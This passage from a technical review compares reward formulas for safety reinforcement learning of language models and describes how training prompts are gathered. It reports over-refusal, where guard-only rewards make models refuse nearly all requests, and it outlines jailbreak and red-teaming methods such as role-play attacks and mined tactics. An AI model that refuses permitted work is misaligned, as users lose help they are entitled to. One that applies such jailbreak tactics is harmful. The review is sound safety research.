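| Thinking | Hybrid | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

A model that refused everything would score close to zero on all four. The guard-only model kept its mathematics scores and lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard, so it evidently still answers ordinary requests. Most of its refusals are on prompts that resemble the training set. It remains unknown how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

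Chen and colleagues' GRPO run on the same model did not increase over-refusal on such requests. But it also reduced harm much less than the guard-only reward did, so it may not have changed the model enough for refusals to spread.

### Why refusal wins

In a code example published by Qwen, Qwen3Guard labels a polite refusal to give bomb-making instructions as both "Safe" and a refusal. The guard-only reward uses only the safety label, so the refusal receives the maximum reward.

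Refusing is also less risky. A careful answer on a dangerous subject earns 0 if the guard misclassifies it or labels it "Controversial", but the guard is unlikely to flag a plain refusal. A policy model that cannot predict which of its answers the guard will flag therefore earns more on average by refusing.

Shared weights strengthen this tendency. Nearly the same refusal fits almost any harmful prompt, so reinforcing it on one prompt makes it more likely on thousands of others. A good harmless answer depends on its prompt, so the model has to find a new one each time. Advice on plotting a thriller, for example, doesn't help with a question about forged documents. The training set also had no benign prompts, on which refusing might have been penalized.

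The short length of refusals may also contribute. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes GSPO, the algorithm that the Qwen team used. GSPO averages over the tokens of a response, so with equal advantages each token in a 30-token refusal has 20 times the weight in the update of a token in a 600-token answer. Length is probably not the main cause, because the refusal rate still reached 95.2% in the thinking mode, where reasoning makes responses much longer.

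The Qwen team did not test these explanations separately or report whether they used a KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues leave the penalty out of their formulas for brevity. A heavy penalty would have kept the model closer to its original mix of refusals and answers, so the outcome looks more like training with a weak penalty or none.

### The hybrid reward

The hybrid reward makes refusing worse than answering harmlessly. It uses a helpfulness score h from WorldPM-HelpSteer2, a preference model, and applies the first line that fits:

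```
r = min(−10, h)   if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
r = min(−5, h)    if the answer is a refusal
r = h             otherwise
```

The "min" caps the reward for an unsafe response at −10, however helpful it is, and the reward for a refusal at −5. As long as h stays above −5, every harmless answer ranks above every refusal, and every refusal ranks above every unsafe response. This order can fail at lower scores. For example, a harmless answer with an h of −12 would rank below an unsafe one at −10. The Qwen team did not report the range of h, so it is unclear whether this happened. They also did not specify whether "Controversial" counts as unsafe here, as it does under the guard-only reward. If it doesn't, an answer with that label can receive its full helpfulness score.

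Under the hybrid reward, whether training encourages or discourages a refusal depends on the other responses in its group. Suppose six of eight responses are unsafe and earn −10, and the other two are refusals at −5. Each refusal then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as under the guard-only reward. Once the model has learned to give harmless answers, a group might contain six of those, each with an h of 2, and two refusals. Each refusal now gets −1.73. The hybrid reward can therefore move the model from harmful responses to refusals and then to harmless answers, while the guard-only reward provides no incentive to replace refusals with harmless answers.

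The Qwen team gives one example of the result. In the prompt, a user who claims to be plotting a thriller asks how someone might stage a relative's fatal accident. The original model gave a detailed method. The hybrid model left out the method and gave advice on motive, misdirection and consequences.

Answers like this are harder to judge than refusals. The two judges differ by only 0.3 points on the guard-only model, but in the non-thinking mode WildGuard rates 98.1% of the hybrid model's responses safe and Qwen3-235B only 86.5%. Qwen3-235B was 17 points stricter on the original model too, so a general difference in standards could explain the gap. By Qwen3-235B's ratings, the share of harmful responses fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, a large improvement but well short of the near-complete safety in WildGuard's ratings. In the thinking mode, Qwen3-235B rated 16.6% of responses harmful.

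The hybrid model beat the original on Arena-Hard in both modes, which makes sense because it was trained on a preference model's scores. In the thinking mode, however, it lost 4.7 points on GPQA and 2.1 on AIME. The guard-only model lost 2.8 points on GPQA and gained slightly on AIME, so adding the helpfulness score to the reward did not preserve these abilities.

The copy of the model card hosted by FriendliAI describes the refusal penalty as a penalty for "unnecessary refusals", but the formula penalises every refusal that the guard detects. Since all the training prompts are harmful, many of those refusals would be reasonable. When a request has no useful harmless answer, a vague deflection with an h of 0 still scores higher than a clear refusal at −5. This training includes no benign prompts, so any reduction in over-refusal on them has to generalise from training on harmful ones.

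A penalty can instead apply only to refusals of benign prompts. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such a penalty for a model that reads both images and text, mixing benign prompts into the training. In early experiments with roughly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model still swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the final reward weights safety far more heavily.

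## Combining safety with helpfulness in one reward

Developers who reward both helpfulness and safety have to decide how to weigh one against the other. They have tried adding the two scores, multiplying them, and maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The choice determines whether a bare refusal scores higher than one that offers something useful, and whether a harmful answer can still receive a high reward by being very helpful.

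### Adding a score for following rules

OpenAI developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4, according to its 2025 blog post *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. The method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written policy that assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. Requests for criminal advice call for a hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Messages from people who want to harm themselves call for a soft refusal that acknowledges their feelings. Requests that only touch on a dangerous subject, such as classifying a hateful text, call for an answer.

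A language model then grades each response on a list of yes-or-no propositions, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user. The propositions are narrow because language models judge narrow questions more accurately than a whole policy at once. The grader's probability of "yes" on proposition i becomes a feature φ_i, and the total reward is

```
R_total = R_helpful + w_1·φ_1 + w_2·φ_2 + ... + w_N·φ_N
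```

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons that contain no unsafe requests. Additional features give the probability that the whole response is ideal, acceptable or disallowed. Prompts that call for a hard refusal have 20 features in all.

Mu and colleagues fit the weights w to examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of known quality. For a harmful request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. The fitting procedure takes every pair in which response a should outrank response b and minimises the average of a hinge loss:

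```
loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))
```

The loss is zero once the preferred response, a, leads by at least one point in combined reward. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. The rule score must then favour the refusal by 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero, so the weights grow large enough to overcome the harmful answer's higher helpfulness score. With so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

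The scheme depends on an accurate grader. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest grader, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two sizes, and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. Models trained with the weaker graders were about as safe as the others but refused more harmless requests.

In the main experiment, Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One had only helpfulness data, another also had human ratings of responses to the safety prompts, and the third had the rule score. Researchers who knew the policy well labelled responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. All figures are percentages, and the F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns:

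| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule score | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Training on human safety data gave the model a lower F1 score than training on no safety data. The safety column makes every model look safer than it is, though, because it counts all responses and 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. The rule-trained model gave unsafe responses to 2.7% of prompts, or about ten. If all ten answered the 70 requests that called for a hard refusal, one in seven of those requests succeeded.

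Mu and colleagues found a lower rate in a larger test, which used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their own grader found disallowed content in 30.7% of the responses from the helpfulness-only model, 4.0% from the rule-trained model and 0.2% from the model trained with human safety data. According to Llama Guard 2, which was not used in training, the rates were 14.3%, 4.8% and 1.2%. The rule score removed most of the harmful content. Human data removed more, but also led to many more refusals.

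In runs with a smaller model, larger weights reduced unsafe responses but increased over-refusal. The fitted weights gave 5.5% unsafe responses and 6.3% over-refusal, while large weights set by hand gave 1.4% and 12.3%. (These figures follow the paper's text because the appendix appears to have its two column headings swapped.) The rules could also correct an overcautious reward model. When Mu and colleagues added the rule score to the reward model trained on human safety data, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points.

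### The run that refused everything

The 84.7% in the table comes from a second attempt. The first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless prompt in the test set, and so had a perfect safety score.

The cause was the comparisons used to train its reward model. Annotators rated four responses to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. For a harmful prompt, the best response was a refusal. For a harmless prompt, a refusal deserved a low rating, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their four responses. Because the training set had equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, it had about three highly rated refusals for every badly rated one. As a result, the reward model scored a refusal of a harmless request almost as highly as a helpful answer, so refusing everything lost very little reward on harmless prompts while earning a high reward on harmful ones.

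Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to ruin the run. To fix this, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and trained again. A rule score avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on which examples annotators collected. If the policy model refuses a harmless request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward drops.

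### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Rule-based rewards still require someone to sort the prompts first, and many prompts are hard to classify. Dual-use requests, such as a technical question about fireworks, can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked such a question of OpenAI's o3, whose safety training taught it either to comply or to refuse. The model fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused a blunter one that asked for the same information.

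Their alternative judges the response instead of the request:

```
r = h · s
```

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and is high if the response is either directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness means doing the task the user set, while indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals in another way, for instance by clearly explaining why the model is declining and offering a safe alternative. A bare refusal does badly on both, so it earns little reward even with a perfect s.

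Both scorers read only the prompt and the final answer, not the reasoning.

Besides changing the reward formula, OpenAI fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on examples of three behaviours: answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and refusing while suggesting an alternative. It also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but a user who states an intention to hurt someone still gets a refusal.

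To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept everything else the same. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sampled four responses to each. A reasoning model graded the safety of each response as 0 or 1 and the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. The last column compares two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

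| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The large gain on malicious prompts should be interpreted in light of the grading scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. One would expect a one-point gain if the model had merely replaced bare refusals with explained ones, which the reward encourages. The dual-use result is stronger evidence, because the model became both safer and slightly more helpful. In the controlled pair, however, safety fell slightly on malicious requests for illicit help.

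Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. An attack success rate does not reflect this improvement because it counts all unsafe responses equally.

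None of these results isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores. The two models in the controlled comparison differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their reward, and Yuan and colleagues did not test adding the same two scores instead. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so they test disguised intent more than deliberate jailbreaks. OpenAI still used the method across its GPT-5 models, according to the GPT-5 system card.

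*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later used the product of safety and helpfulness to evaluate models. It contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. It multiplies a 0-or-1 safety label by a helpfulness score and averages the results. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models, at 0.56, and the average was 0.42. No model could come close to 1, because a safe response to a malicious prompt can often offer little help.

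Their results on dual-use prompts show a weakness in safe-completion training. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Vagueness itself may not be the cause, since models may have kept to generalities mainly on the riskier prompts. But a safety scorer that treats a lack of detail as proof of safety would reward many harmful responses.

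Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that it should limit its answer or refuse, so its failures came largely from writing the answer rather than from misjudging the request. Small changes in wording also affected safety, as a quarter of the sets of five paraphrases drew both safe and unsafe responses across all models.

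### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, score helpfulness and harm with separate models and let training adjust the balance between them. Their crowdworkers ranked the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference.

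The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness data train a cost model C, whose score rises with harm. As with any preference model, comparisons alone would leave it without a point at which a response becomes harmful, so Dai and colleagues add the labels to the loss:

```
loss = − log σ( C(worse) − C(better) )
       − log σ( l_worse · C(worse) ) − log σ( l_better · C(better) )
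```

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, "worse" is the more harmful response of the pair, and each l is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first line trains the model to rank responses by harmfulness, and the second pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. The full version matched the safety labels 95.6% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two, while a version without the second line matched them only 55.4% of the time.

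The training problem is then to maximise the average R while keeping the average C + d at or below zero, where d sets how strict the limit is. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm. The policy model trains to increase

```
average R − λ · (average C + d)
```

and after each step the program updates the price:

```
ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average C + d)
```

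When responses are too harmful on average, the bracket is positive and λ rises. Once they meet the limit, λ falls, and helpfulness counts for more. λ changes faster when it is high than when it is low, and it never becomes negative. In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. If the average cost had stayed at 2, λ would have reached 2 after about 25 updates and 4 after about 13 more. If the average cost had then been −2, λ would have returned to 2 in about 13 updates and to 1 in another 25, and would have needed 50 more to reach 0.5.

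During training, λ shrank once the average cost met the limit. Dai and colleagues tightened that limit to −3 in the second and third rounds. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly aimed to keep it harmless and make it more helpful.

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model that often complied with harmful requests. Human labellers judged 53.08% of its responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model after three rounds of training. In human comparisons, labellers also rated the final model more helpful. The multiplier can't explain all of the improvement, because each round also brought new human labels, and the last two added prompts from red-teaming.

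Dai and colleagues also trained with R − ν · C, holding ν fixed at each of seven values from 0.01 to 100. At 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, training improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of a weight adjusted during training. In a test directly relevant to guard models, they used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model. The classifier had learned only whether a response is harmful, while the cost model had also learned from comparisons which of two responses is worse.

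The limit's main weakness is that it applies to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of +20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first applied the constraint to every response, then switched to the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter version. After the first round, red-teamers also found responses in which the model declined a request but revealed harmful details while explaining why. A reward that gave full credit for refusing would not have penalized those details.

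### The same four responses under each formula

A small example shows where the constructions differ. Suppose a user makes a request that the content policy requires the model to refuse, and the model samples four responses. All the scores below are invented, but the rule scores use four of the equally spaced values that Mu and colleagues tried as hand-set weights: 1 for an ideal refusal, 1/3 for an acceptable refusal with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for the wrong behaviour without disallowed content, and −1 for disallowed content. Their policy requires hard refusals to be short, so the refusal that offers alternatives counts as flawed.

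| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Rule score | Cost C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe full answer | 1.0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | +0.33 | −1 |
| Borderline partial answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.33 | −0.2 |

The added reward is h plus the rule score, the multiplied reward is h · s, and the constrained reward is h − λ · C, here at three values of λ:

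| Response | Added | Multiplied | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe full answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.90** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Bare refusal | **1.10** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.93 | **0.60** | 0.70 | **1.10** | **2.60** |
| Borderline partial answer | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

The added reward ranks the bare refusal first because the rules require a bare refusal here. The product ranks it third, just above the unsafe answer. If GRPO trained on these four responses, the added reward would give the bare refusal an advantage of +1.11 and make it more common, while the product would give it an advantage of −0.78 and make it less common.

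Sums are sensitive to scale. If the helpfulness model's scores covered a range five times as wide, the unsafe answer would have the highest sum, 4.0, ahead of the partial answer's 3.67. This is why Mu and colleagues fit the weights to the reward model in use. Multiplying every h by five doesn't change how the product ranks the answers, and an s of 0 still makes the product 0 however helpful the answer is. But h must not be negative. With raw preference-model scores, a safe response at −2 would rank below an unsafe one at 0.

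The two formulas also behave differently when every response in a group is fully unsafe. The product gives them all a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a sum, the rewards still vary with helpfulness, so GRPO would reinforce the most helpful of the harmful answers. The Qwen team's hybrid reward mostly avoids this by capping the reward for unsafe responses at −10.

In borderline cases, the product depends heavily on the exact value of s. The partial answer loses to the refusal with alternatives when s is 0.6 but wins when s is above 0.75. Few downloadable guards are accurate enough to distinguish between these values reliably.

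The constrained reward's ranking of the four responses depends on λ. The unsafe answer ranks first at a λ of 0.1, the ranking matches the product's at 0.5, and the bare refusal ranks above the partial answer at 2. If the policy model produced the four responses equally often, the average cost would be −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero, so λ would fall. Once λ dropped below about 0.17, the unsafe answer would have the highest reward. Unsafe answers would then become more common until the average cost exceeded the limit and raised λ again. Almost eliminating unsafe answers therefore requires a limit well below zero, like the −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

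### Later rewards

Some newer designs use safety as a gate. On safety prompts, *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, gives unsafe final answers a fixed negative score and scores safe ones by helpfulness. It adds a separate reward for safe search queries because searching made answers more helpful but could raise the risk when the queries were unsafe. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses only rewards of 0 and 1. Any safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1, while a response to a benign prompt must be both safe and not a refusal to earn 1. Over-refusal therefore earns the same 0 as a harmful response, but the reward does not encourage the model to do better than a bare refusal on harmful prompts.

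Others assign separate points for each combination of prompt and behaviour, and the point values imply a threshold for refusing. In one reward from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), refusing a risky prompt earns 3 and answering it earns −3, while refusing a benign prompt earns −1.5 and answering it earns 1.5. Let p be the model's estimate of the chance that a prompt is risky. Refusing pays better on average when

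```
3p − 1.5(1 − p)  >  −3p + 1.5(1 − p)
```

which simplifies to p > 1/3. A model that thinks a request is probably harmless, but only 60% sure, should refuse it. On prompts labelled ambiguous, a refusal earns 2 and an answer 0.5, so refusing always pays. The researchers built this asymmetry in deliberately. In a second version, they lowered the reward for refusing ambiguous prompts to −0.2, which removed the incentive.

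*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) builds directly on the rule-based approach, with Qwen3Guard as the grader. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. On a sensitive prompt, safety earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0, so a safe answer earns three times as much as a refusal. If the two parts are added together, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt earns 1.0, which is also more than a refusal earns.

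Extra reward terms can interfere with safety in less obvious ways. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* trains a model to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Its reward adds safety, helpfulness and a bonus for asking fewer questions, then subtracts a penalty for over-refusal. An earlier version borrowed its efficiency bonus from work outside safety, and that bonus discouraged questions precisely when the request was risky. The final version gives the bonus too little weight to override safety.

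Direct comparisons between formulas are rare. *SafeCap* (2026) compares its own objective with a plain weighted difference between usefulness and risk, using models that read images. In short runs, the weighted difference made the model safer under one test protocol but less useful. In longer runs, the model trained with the weighted difference also refused more often, at 63.4% against 55.2% on FigStep, a set of harmful requests, and 56.3% against 49.6% on MM-SafetyBench. Refusals on two general benchmarks stayed below 2%. A penalty that applied only above a target level of risk gave a smaller safety gain and also reduced usefulness. The paper doesn't give the weights, so the extra refusals could come from either a heavier weight on risk or the formula itself.

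With GRPO, normalisation also affects how much each part of the reward counts. If the parts are simply summed, the one that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantages. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that normalises each part separately before combining them. Its reward adds a bonus to the safety score when the model reconsiders and then answers safely, and subtracts the same amount when it reconsiders and still produces harm. Separate normalisation keeps the safety score from outweighing a small bonus. It would also preserve the influence of a helpfulness score whose differences within a group are mostly noise.

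## Where the training prompts come from

A reward scores only responses to the prompts drawn during training. Developers get those prompts by paying people to attack the model, searching logs of real conversations, having language models write jailbreak prompts, or running a large collection of prompts through the model and keeping the ones it fails on. Many training sets combine these methods. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small reasoning model on harmful prompts from two public collections and from an automated search for prompts that successfully attacked an earlier stage of the same model.

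### What each source covers

People can follow up on a reply and look for harms that nobody put on a list. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowdworkers, hired by Anthropic, to get harmful output from its models. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model partly on comparisons from this work. Coverage was uneven. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and because most were paid a fixed amount per set of conversations, some saved time with a template that asked for an insult for one group after another. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained on Python. Anthropic's own staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, but the released attacks include no such role-play. Some workers asked for bomb or drug recipes, and the researchers didn't know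 whether those workers could tell a working answer from a made-up one.

Logs of real conversations contain jailbreak tactics from users who wanted a harmful answer. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search of two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation model flagged, tried the prompts on a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. GPT-4 found an average of 6.3 jailbreak tactics in each, such as opening with a content warning. A sample of prompts from Anthropic's crowdworkers averaged 1.8. The filter explains part of the difference, because only the user prompts were selected for having drawn a harmful answer from a model.

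A log search finds only the harms that the moderation model recognises. *WildTeaming* counted a conversation if the model flagged either the prompt or the response, because the model sometimes missed subtle prompts. Prompts about harms the model doesn't recognise will be mostly missing from the training set. If the developer also uses a similar model for the reward, harmful answers to the few that remain will get the full reward.

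Sorting the prompts adds more errors. Mu and colleagues collected their safety prompts with a moderation model and used an automatic label to choose the set of rules for each one. Of the prompts automatically labelled as ones to answer, 15% had a different human label. On those prompts, the reward may have penalised a correct refusal.

*WildTeaming* used the tactics it had mined to build WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and language models then disguised such requests with two to seven tactics each, producing 82,728 jailbreak prompts. Another 50,050 prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, and 78,706 put a harmless request in the form of a jailbreak. The researchers decided beforehand whether each prompt should be harmful, so every prompt has a label. But the dataset can only recombine tactics that users had already tried,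 within categories that the researchers had thought of.

Choosing prompts that a model fails on tailors the collection to that model. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts and had three guard models vote on every response. The model responded safely all 64 times to 2,607 of the prompts, so more than half of a collection designed to make models fail produced no failures to train on. It responded harmfully every time to 5 prompts and had mixed results on the other 2,388.

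Such a selection contains no attack that the original pool lacks, and it goes out of date as training changes the model. The judges' mistakes also affect which prompts are selected. In the easier half of the 2,388 prompts, 39% had exactly one of 64 responses judged harmful, so one misjudged response per prompt would have been enough to include them.

### Why some prompts teach nothing

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, and the guard model rates six safe and two unsafe. With a 0-or-1 reward, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the advantages are

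```
safe:    (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58
unsafe:  (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73
```

The update makes each of the six safe responses a little more likely and each of the two unsafe ones much less likely.

GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group. If all eight responses to a prompt are safe, every reward equals the group mean of 1, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are unsafe.

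The signal does not fade out gradually as a group becomes more uniform. In this table, the total push is the sum of the eight advantages with their signs ignored:

| Safe responses in eight | Advantage of each safe one | Advantage of each unsafe one | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
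| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

When one of the eight sampled responses gets a different reward from the other seven, the training update is two thirds of its maximum size. The model therefore learns from a prompt only if at least one reward in the sample differs.

A model that already has safety training usually doesn't give a mix of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues tested 5,000 prompts, and the failure rates they report imply that if GRPO drew eight responses to each, only about a quarter of the groups would be mixed. Nearly all the others would be entirely safe. Those groups waste computation, but they don't leave failures uncorrected as entirely unsafe groups do.

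The Qwen team dropped uniform prompts, those whose sampled responses all receive the same reward, once before training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, filters throughout training by drawing prompts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. A single filter at the start permanently removes a prompt that gets only unsafe responses, while repeated filtering lets that prompt return later, when training on other prompts may have made the model safer.

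Both filters still favour prompts of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises *DAPO* for this and proposes sampling more responses to hard prompts instead. If a model responds safely to a prompt 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has an 8% chance of including both safe and unsafe ones, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, concluding that when a model nearly always gets a prompt wrong, it learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled more than to repeat the right ones. Most of the wrong answers fall in uniform groups and have an advantage of zero, so discarding those groups raises the average push against a wrong answer. The rare right answer nearly always falls in a mixed group, so the average push towards it hardly changes. The paper may overstate this effect, because the advantages within each group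 still sum to zero.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes another option, which is to keep the uniform groups but score each response against a fixed number instead of the group's mean. Against a fixed 0.5, eight unsafe responses would all get a negative advantage. Training would make those eight responses less likely without reinforcing any safe one, so much of the lost probability could go to other harmful responses.

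*CHASE* uses supervised training for these prompts. Its first stage trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of about 800 prompts each. One set contained plain harmful requests, which the model already refused, and the other contained rewrites by a trained attacker, which the model had answered. A harmful answer earned a reward of 0, while a refusal earned 0.55 plus up to 0.45 for quality. This raised the refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%.

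The paper attributes the shortfall to near-zero advantages on both kinds of prompt. That is correct for rewrites that the model always answers, since every reward is then 0. But on the plain requests, refusals of different quality earn different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. Part of the GRPO stage was probably spent improving refusals that the model already gave.

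The second stage trains the model on its own best refusals. For rewrites that the model never refused, another language model wrote the target refusal. Supervised training can use this target even if the model was unlikely to write it, because it directly raises the probability of a given text. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar fix for five prompts they had to drop because their model never gave a safe response to copy.

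### Adding benign prompts

A model trained only on harmful prompts can't learn where to stop refusing. Adding harmless prompts also lets the designer reward each kind differently instead of combining safety and helpfulness in one formula. Kim and colleagues reward only safety on harmful prompts and only helpfulness on harmless ones, and Chen and colleagues make a similar split. The proportion of each kind of prompt then largely sets the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, as weights do in a combined reward.

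In their runs with rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Their main runs used equal numbers of each. Prompts that call for a soft refusal were at first only about a quarter as common as those that call for an answer. Raising them to about the same number improved the style of these refusals without worsening the other safety measures.

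Kim and colleagues trained on 2,000 prompts and set the share of harmful ones at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. A higher share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also refused more and reasoned less. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model refused even harmless requests. Some of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. The rest came from OR-Bench and sounded harmful but weren't, and adding them reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

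The most detailed figures come from Gupta and colleagues, who used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. For each prompt that sometimes beat the model, they picked one of the model's own harmless responses and trained the model to reproduce it. One version used the hardest half of these prompts, and another used a random half. They then repeated both with one benign prompt for every harmful one. The benign prompts looked like jailbreaks, with role-play and elaborate framing, but asked for nothing harmful. All figures are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the ranges cover two test sets:

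| Training prompts | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardMix | Refusals, jailbreak-shaped benign | Refusals, plain benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 20–22 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 0.3 | 80–84 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 74–79 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, plus benign | 5.1 | 2.9 | 49–51 | 14.3 |
| Random half, plus benign | 7.9 | 4.4 | 30–40 | 16.7 |

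Adding benign prompts to the hardest harmful ones raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 2.1% to 5.1%. Across both versions, refusals of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, still well above the original model's rate. On WildGuardMix, the benign prompts cancelled almost all of the safety gain from the hardest half and left the model trained on the random half less safe than the original. A model trained only on benign prompts had an even higher attack success rate, 5.0%, so the harmful prompts were offsetting some damage from the fine-tuning itself.

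Choosing the hardest prompts made the model safer on both tests once benign prompts were added to the training set, but the model also refused more benign prompts that resembled harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learns finer distinctions from easier prompts.

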